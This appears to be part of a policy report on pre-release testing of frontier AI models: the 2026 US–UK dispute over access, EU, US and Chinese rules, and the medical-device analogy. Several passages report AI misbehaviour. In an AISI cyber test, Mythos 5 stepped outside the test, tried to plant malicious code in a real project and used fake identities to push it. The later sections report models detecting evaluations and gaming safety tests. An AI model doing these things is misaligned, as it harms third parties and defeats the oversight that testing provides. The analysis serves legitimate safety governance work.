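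Members also have unequal amounts of information to share. Britain and the United States have frontier AI companies and work directly with them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should, in their own interest, share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Under that approach, a Kenyan or Australian official would probably receive good advice on how to test models but only some of what the British and American institutes had found. The Canadian institute favours sharing jailbreak results with government institutes, which would narrow the gap. But neither proposal is binding, and a company that gives one government access to an unreleased model may object if that government shares the results with nine others.

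## Who may test a model first: the 2026 dispute between Washington and London

The common guidance on testing helps only an evaluator who already has the model. The Network mostly avoided this problem in its joint tests by choosing models that anyone can download. The strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and Britain's AISI can test them before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not seen. Later that month newspapers reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

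### How AISI gets a model before release

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States had the same.

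*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers access to its models at several stages of development, configurations it never released and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They pass such findings to the company, which can fix the problem before the model's public release.

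The American institute, CAISI, has often worked alongside AISI. In late 2024 the two published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while AISI had attacked the product's safeguards against biological misuse.

### A model withheld and a request from the White House

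The American government became more involved in AI model releases over the summer of 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The same month, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

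In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official denied this, telling reporters that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the UK's AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept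 a major model from the institute before launch.

AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's safeguards block many of the questions an evaluator most wants to ask.

The British government did not criticise Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

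On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official also said the government had a right to go first "because they're American companies" and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

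On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between two newspaper reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1.

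### What officials confirmed

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Unnamed sources in the *Financial Times*; AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
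| The White House asked for US review first | Two unnamed people in Politico, one a senior US official; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The request explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Press accounts; Anthropic has not given its reason |
| The White House reversed its decision | The *Telegraph*; no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies |

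Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) cites Politico's two sources. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, reports the lack of comment on the reversal. The request itself is fairly well established, since unnamed officials on both sides, who had different interests, confirmed it.

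The evidence linking the policy to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Butcher writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Politico reported only a request, and said Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. It is also odd that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had likewise limited to selected US organisations. If the policy applied to every frontier model, American reviewers must have finished with those two in time for AISI to test them too. That would mean the policy set the order of testing, and Mythos 5.1 launched before AISI's turn came.

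A mishap at AISI is another possible explanation. That summer its testers told Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and used fake identities to try to persuade the person who had to approve it. That person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations, as Ticong reports. The timing is consistent with this pause having kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but neither side has said that it did.

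### Since the reversal

AISI and Anthropic were working together again in public by 23 October, when they published parallel reviews of the Mythos 5 incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better or because the models recognised that they were in a test.

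It is still unclear whether AISI has tested Mythos 5.1. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated all four as models AISI would not test.

The institute's standing at home has not suffered. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read out parts of a letter from its directors to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If so, companies use their newest models well before release, and a test just before launch comes late even when AISI gets to run one.

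### Should American testers go first?

The American argument is strongest for models that are good at hacking. If a new model can find unknown flaws in a widely used operating system, the first government to test it can repair its own computers before others learn of the flaws. The developers are American companies, and a government would not normally let a foreign agency examine a potential weapon before its own agencies do. If American reviewers work quickly, the British lose only a little time. Each additional tester also creates another place from which a dangerous finding could leak, and AISI's mishap shows that testing itself can go wrong.

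But British ministries and hospitals run much the same software as American ones, so they need the repair time too. And once paying customers can use a model, keeping it from British testers no longer protects American systems. The leak argument is also weak if the companies are the easier target. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

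How much AISI loses by going second depends on how long the first review takes. If a developer hands over its model 30 days before release, as envisaged in the June order, and American testers use 25 of them, AISI has five. Its testers can find some problems in hours, so five days would still be useful, but that is probably too short for the company to repair a safeguard and for AISI to attack it again. If the company launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model before release.

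The loss of a second opinion seems more serious. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Even equally good testers make mistakes that only a comparison reveals. The 2024 pilot, for example, exposed a faulty mathematics score.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that this test does not predict real-world behaviour. A second, outside evaluator could examine how much of the drop came from the model detecting that it was in a simulation rather than from safer behaviour. The private auditors that American companies have promised to hire could also look into this, but they would be working for the companies.

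Depending on one government also means depending on its methods, which are partly secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials had told a handful of companies they would not publish it. British officials relying on an American result would therefore not know how the testers had reached it unless Washington told them privately. The Network's guidance on disclosure was meant to prevent this.

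### A shared method without a model

In September 2026 AISI had the staff, the common guidance and the software to test Mythos 5.1, but it could not score the model because it did not have it. Device regulators rarely face this problem, because a manufacturer that wants to sell a pacemaker in a country has to give that country's reviewers what they ask for, while AI developers can sell in Britain without showing AISI anything.

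The four-level scale presupposes that evaluators have access to the model. Two institutes can agree on vocabulary and method, but they cannot compare evidence if only one of them has the model. The other can still test downloadable models, but these trail the closed ones, so it would be warning its government about capabilities that closed models had reached months earlier.

Most members of the Network have never had the early access to models that AISI briefly lost. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1 at that point.

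### Canada, and a different job for AISI

On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from May 2024. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says the two countries will develop interoperable security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

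The partnership's plan to share information through Five Eyes channels may matter most. These intelligence-sharing arrangements between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States already have rules for sensitive material, so they could serve as the secure channel that the Canadian institute wanted. Canada could then see British findings that are too dangerous to publish. The plan does not give either country access to a model, and it is hardly a way to bypass Washington, since the United States belongs to the Five Eyes. The AI Security Institute had also announced closer cooperation with Australia in May and Germany in June.

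Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British market for AI testing by developing Inspect into an industry standard and helping to set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify those firms. They also suggest that AISI concentrate on neglected research, such as ways to identify and trace AI agents. These are sensible uses of its staff, though building the market would need a wider mandate. But certified firms need access to models too, so for frontier models the proposal passes the access problem from AISI to those firms. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute is more pessimistic and calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

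### Would legal powers help?

Others want Parliament to compel access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that an earlier plan for an AI bill would have turned the institute into an arm's-length body. The institute remains part of a government department. Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped working.

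The measures before Parliament in the autumn addressed issues other than who may test a model first. Narayan planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill to tighten reporting of AI-related breaches at critical infrastructure companies. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

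Britain could make testing by AISI a legal condition of selling a model there. This would work if only the developer was reluctant, since few companies would give up British customers to avoid a test. It would work less well if Washington told the developer not to share the model. The company would then have to break one government's rules or withdraw from the British market, and withdrawal would leave British businesses without the model and AISI still unable to test it. The June export restrictions showed that the United States is willing to cut off foreign users itself.

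Britain needs an agreement with the United States to guard against that kind of refusal. Burnham has said he wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to reach a deal to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. A narrower deal on how many days before release AISI receives models might be easier to reach, because Washington has already let the institute test most of them.

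## The laws and commitments that AI evaluations would serve

Even if AISI could test every new model, it could not stop a release. By contrast, the European Union can now order a company to reduce a model's risks, and China keeps chatbots that fail a content test off its market. The American government relies mainly on promises from companies. A shared testing standard would therefore have different effects in each place.

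### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or wide use could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 55 requires the evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but nobody had agreed on such protocols when the law passed in 2024.

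For now, companies can follow a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they can meet their duties on safety and security. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

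The Code's appendix on evaluations requires three qualities that scientists expect of any experiment:

- **Internal validity** means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 pilot lacked it, because the software marked correct answers wrong.
- **External validity** means that the result holds outside the test. An agent that behaves well because it has noticed the simulation may behave differently with a real bank account.
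- **Reproducibility** means that another team can repeat the test and get much the same answer.

The appendix also requires testers to try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the criminals they are worried about would, and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. For most risks, 20 business days is a suitable period for the work.

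A company must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless its model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must have expertise and secure systems and promise to protect trade secrets, but the Code's qualifications do not mention nationality. Britain's AISI could therefore plausibly serve as an evaluator, and its findings would then reach European regulators without a treaty.

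The Code also mentions the Network by its old name. When companies list a model's risks, they must consider information from bodies such as the Network, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. This provision is narrow, but it is the clearest place in any of these laws where the institutes' joint work could be taken into account.

### The company sets the threshold

The Code lets each company define its own risk tiers instead of setting a common pass mark. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements in the model. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

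The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random sampling stops the company from picking flattering examples, though five is few for a test with thousands of attempts. The AI Office can ask for more.

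The AI Office does not approve models in advance. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one. Companies may also black out whatever their own country's national security laws require. If the US government classified a finding about a model's hacking ability, European officials could receive a report that omits it.

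### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and find another way to show that they do.

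The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

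No other Western authority has powers over frontier models comparable to the EU's, but the EU's powers have limits. They cover models that companies offer in the EU, so they would probably not reach a model released only to American customers, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1. The AI Office may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

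The European Commission held technical discussions with companies for a year before it could fine anyone. Its publication *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes new tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may know about a bad test result that a company left out of its report.

### Why the European technical standards are late

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies were supposed to show compliance with these rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies.

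The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to deliver these documents by spring 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among volunteer experts from more than 30 countries. They also had to cover risks to fundamental rights, which engineers have little experience writing into standards.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards and the assessment bodies were ready. The final law set fixed dates instead. The European Commission reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. In the original act, these products include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment.

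The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models. Oddly, the Commission can already enforce duties for the models whose risks are hardest to measure, with a voluntary code to explain them, while the standards for more ordinary software are not yet ready.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

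1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the measures as a start.

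The accord had no deadlines until December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

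### What will the auditors audit against?

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Each company will also write its own standards, so six auditors could give six favourable opinions that mean different things. In the single audit program for medical devices, all auditors follow one public manual, and regulators decide which firms may use it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow assignment, or assess controls that it had helped to design. Customers might then read a favourable report on a few controls as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, public methods, disclosure of business ties and outside checks on the auditors' work. Desai runs an audit firm that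 would probably benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

Several documents could fill this gap, though none is part of the accord. Each company that signed the EU's Code already has a safety framework, which an auditor could compare with the company's conduct. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC have combined an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The Network's guidance could help with automated benchmarks, but it does not cover safeguards or agents.

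An audit of controls also checks something different from an evaluation of a model. An auditor might confirm that a company ran its hacking test on time, recorded the result and told the board, without learning how well the model can hack. Device regulators separate the factory audit from the product review for the same reason. The accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so one company could satisfy it with a paperwork review and another with a month of attacks on the model.

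Checking the paperwork could still be worthwhile. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its model hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An auditor with access to internal messages might have found the ignored concerns without testing the model.

### Congress and the states

Evaluation results have hardly any legal effect under federal law. The government's early access under the June order is voluntary, as are CAISI's testing agreements. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the order assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to write the framework for early access.

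Congress is deadlocked, and Trump opposes new federal safety rules. The White House has proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The framework had not become law when AGORA catalogued it in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

Most state legislation concerns chatbots and automated decisions, but California is the main exception. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident already cite this law, according to Duball. A similar New York act takes effect in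 January 2027.

California and the EU both hold a company to limits it sets for itself. The main difference is that the European Commission can inspect the model and demand further safeguards, while California can mostly punish a company for breaking its commitments or failing to report.

### China's pass marks

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The 2024 technical document for this assessment, TC260-003, sets numerical thresholds. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard developed from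 this document, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

These are the only numerical pass marks in the four regimes, but they mainly concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and help with weapons but sets no test for either.

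On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. If the new standards include tests for dangerous capabilities, they could have pass marks that no Western government has yet been willing to set.

China does not belong to the Network. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and a group of Chinese institutions set up a counterpart to the Western institutes in early 2025. Western institutes can download and test many Chinese models without such contact, but Chinese testers cannot download the strongest American ones.

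### What ISO and IEC standards could add

American, Chinese and European experts write AI standards together on a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which first met in Beijing in 2018. The committee's standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, roughly as ISO 13485 does for medical devices. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the firms that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, so it could address part of Desai's complaint. The committee is also working on a series about testing, ISO/IEC 42119, with planned parts on attacking models to find weaknesses and on judging the text they produce.

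None of these documents specifies how capable of helping with a cyberattack a model may be before its developer should stop. An ISO standard also typically takes about three years to produce, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The Network produced its narrower guidance in seven months.

Using an ISO or IEC standard in law takes a further step, which differs by jurisdiction:

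- In the EU, the European standards bodies would have to adopt the text and the Commission would have to cite it. For general-purpose models there is a shorter route, because the Code accepts that companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.
- In the United States, a regulator can write a standard into its rules, as the FDA did with ISO 13485. No federal agency has the power to set binding safety rules for frontier models, so Congress would have to act first.
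- China can adopt the text as a national standard, as it has with ISO/IEC 42001. Such standards are mostly recommendations until a regulator makes approval depend on them.

Politics could also be an obstacle. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A voluntary technical standard is compatible with that position, but a treaty making such a standard binding would be harder to reconcile with it.

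| | Who tests | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also evaluate | The developer's own risk tiers | The developer must not release until it finds the risk acceptable; the Commission can demand changes, restrict sales and impose fines |
| United States | The developer; CAISI by agreement; auditors whom the developer hires | None in the accord; the developer's own framework in California | No federal penalty; up to $1 million per violation in California |
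| China | The provider or a firm it hires, before registration | 90% acceptable answers and 95% correct refusals | No lawful public launch without registration |
| ISO and IEC | Whoever uses the standard | No limits on dangerous capabilities | None, unless a law or contract cites the standard |

### One test result in Europe and America

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into a practice company network without help. The model succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, or 45%. The developer's framework places a model in the highest risk tier at 50%.

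In Europe, the Code requires the company to allow a safety margin for uncertainty when it compares the model's 45% score with the 50% threshold. With only 20 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%, and better prompts might raise it, so a careful company would treat the model as having reached the tier. The company would then need the safeguards it had promised for that tier, such as blocking hacking requests or selling only to vetted customers, and a fresh assessment before release. The AI Office would receive the score, the method and sample transcripts. If it found the company's reasoning weak, it could obtain access to the model and demand more.

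Under the American accord, the result would go to the company's internal team and perhaps to the board committee. The outside auditor might check that the test had taken place. The company would not have to tell the government or delay the release. California law would require it to publish a summary of its risk assessment but has no rule on safety margins, so a 45% result would count as below the threshold unless the company's framework includes a margin.

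The contrast would exist even if CAISI and the AI Office had both run the test and agreed on the score. It can also arise within Europe, where a competitor that had set its highest tier at 80% might have no extra duty after the same result. In China the score would probably not matter, but the model could not register if only 88% of its answers to the Chinese content questions were acceptable.

### Does access produce evidence?

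Critics of the accord doubt that hiring auditors will reveal much. Leading companies had already promised outside evaluators access to their operations when Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), days before the signing. The paper raised the problem of making the results useful. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and still produce nothing a foreign official can use if, for example, the company chose the questions, supplied a weakened model or withheld the report. The pilot of the single audit program had a milder version of this problem, because regulators could not always use the full audit reports they received.

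A second auditor calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work. The risk of undercutting seems serious because the companies choose and pay their auditors.

One reply is that rules would be premature. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and their methods are still changing. Strict qualifications might leave nobody to do the work, which is presumably why the EU's Code has an exception for companies that find no suitable evaluator. Expensive audits could also shut out smaller developers, as Desai acknowledges. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the voluntary approach as mostly a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though questions remain.

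This reply is a good argument against detailed rules on how to test, but a much weaker one against rules on disclosure, which don't depend on a mature science of evaluation. The EU's Code lets outside evaluators control the publication of their findings, and requires companies to describe the access they gave those evaluators. After a model's release, a company must not retaliate against independent evaluators and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

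Four of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have already accepted these terms in Europe. They could write the same terms into their American audit contracts by the end of December without waiting for Congress. If they also published their minimum standards in January, outsiders could at least see what a favourable audit meant. Meta and Nvidia have made no such promise in Europe, so their auditors would have fewer existing commitments to work from.

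## How far the medical device record applies to frontier AI

The table places each case at the highest level of agreement that it reached in practice.

| Case | Highest level reached |
|---|---|
| US–EU device annex of 1998 | None, though the treaty provided for shared evidence |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Shared evidence, with Canada close to a shared decision |
| IMDRF documents on medical software | Shared vocabulary and the outline of a shared method |
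| Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Australia | Shared decision between Switzerland and the EU until 2021, mostly one-sided acceptance since |
| Joint tests of AI models | Most of a shared method |
| Common guidance on language model tests | Shared method for one kind of test |
| Access to unreleased models | None, because one side lacked the model |
| Laws and commitments on AI | None across borders, though the EU's Code leaves room for shared evidence |

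The device cases show more convergence than the AI cases. One reason may be that device regulators have been working on it since 1992, but they also had advantages that the AI institutes mostly lack.

### What device regulators had to work with

Device cooperation worked best when the law on each side already required a check, what the regulators inspected stayed the same for a while, they had agreed on a standard, many manufacturers wanted to sell in many countries, and each regulator still made its own final decision. These conditions don't guarantee success. The 1998 annex met all of them except the agreed standard, and it never started.

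A shared audit saves work only if the law would otherwise require several. The European Union legally requires frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities, but American federal law does not. Britain had passed no law making evaluations mandatory by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A British result therefore can't replace a compulsory American test, and the EU is the only Western jurisdiction where a foreign institute's findings could replace legally required testing.

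Frontier models also change much faster than factories. Device auditors work on a three-year cycle, and a European certificate can last five years. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 by June 2026, Fable 5.1 by September and Fable 5.2 by November.

The tests become outdated almost as quickly. OpenAI introduced harder safety tests because its models had nearly mastered the old ones, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions for the same reason. In another test, Astra resisted attempts to override its instructions 99.99% of the time, so its successor can't do measurably better. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. It also logged six changes to the Astra card in the first four weeks, one of them to correct results from a misconfigured health test. Two governments will have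 even more trouble comparing scores than a single company that can't compare its own between releases.

The institutes have agreed on a standard for only part of their work. Evaluations gave officials a shared language that made early cooperation agreements easier, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The common guidance of July 2026 added a method for automated benchmarks. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint (the outcome a medical trial counts) or an airworthiness standard.

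Device regulators also had thousands of companies asking for less duplication. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, mostly American and Chinese, and each could in principle negotiate with every institute separately. They would still benefit from a shared test. The EU's Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. If the ten members of the Network each took that long, one after another, a developer would wait 200 business days, or more than nine months. Developers don't face this delay now because most members never ask to evaluate their models and have no power to require it.

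AI institutes easily meet the last condition, but this matters little because most have no release decision to make. At a workshop described in IMDRF's *Outcome Statement* (2026), regulators and manufacturers named legal limits as the main barrier to reliance, and listed trust, pilots and transparency among the things that help. The AI institutes have run pilots and been fairly open about their methods. But while device regulators' laws can forbid them to use a foreign assessment, AI institutes usually lack the legal authority to make decisions based on one.

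### Results that are dangerous to share

A leaked factory audit report costs a company money, but a leaked report on a model's hacking ability can do more damage. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. The details of such a test may include the flaws the model found.

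Evaluation methods can be sensitive too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can also make the model more useful. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as a prompting trick and now appears in the standing instructions of some commercial models. An institute that explains in full how it got a high score may show rivals how to improve their models. The Network's advice to document every setting is therefore easiest to follow for the least dangerous tests.

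### When the model recognises the test

An infusion pump works the same way on a test bench as it does in a hospital, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a paper with two authors from Britain's AISI, measured how well models can tell the two apart. Twelve models answered questions about where 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from, 413 of them from tests and 333 from real use. Shown one record of each kind, the weakest models would in effect pick out the test 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest did best.

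*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reports findings by the lab Neo Research that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

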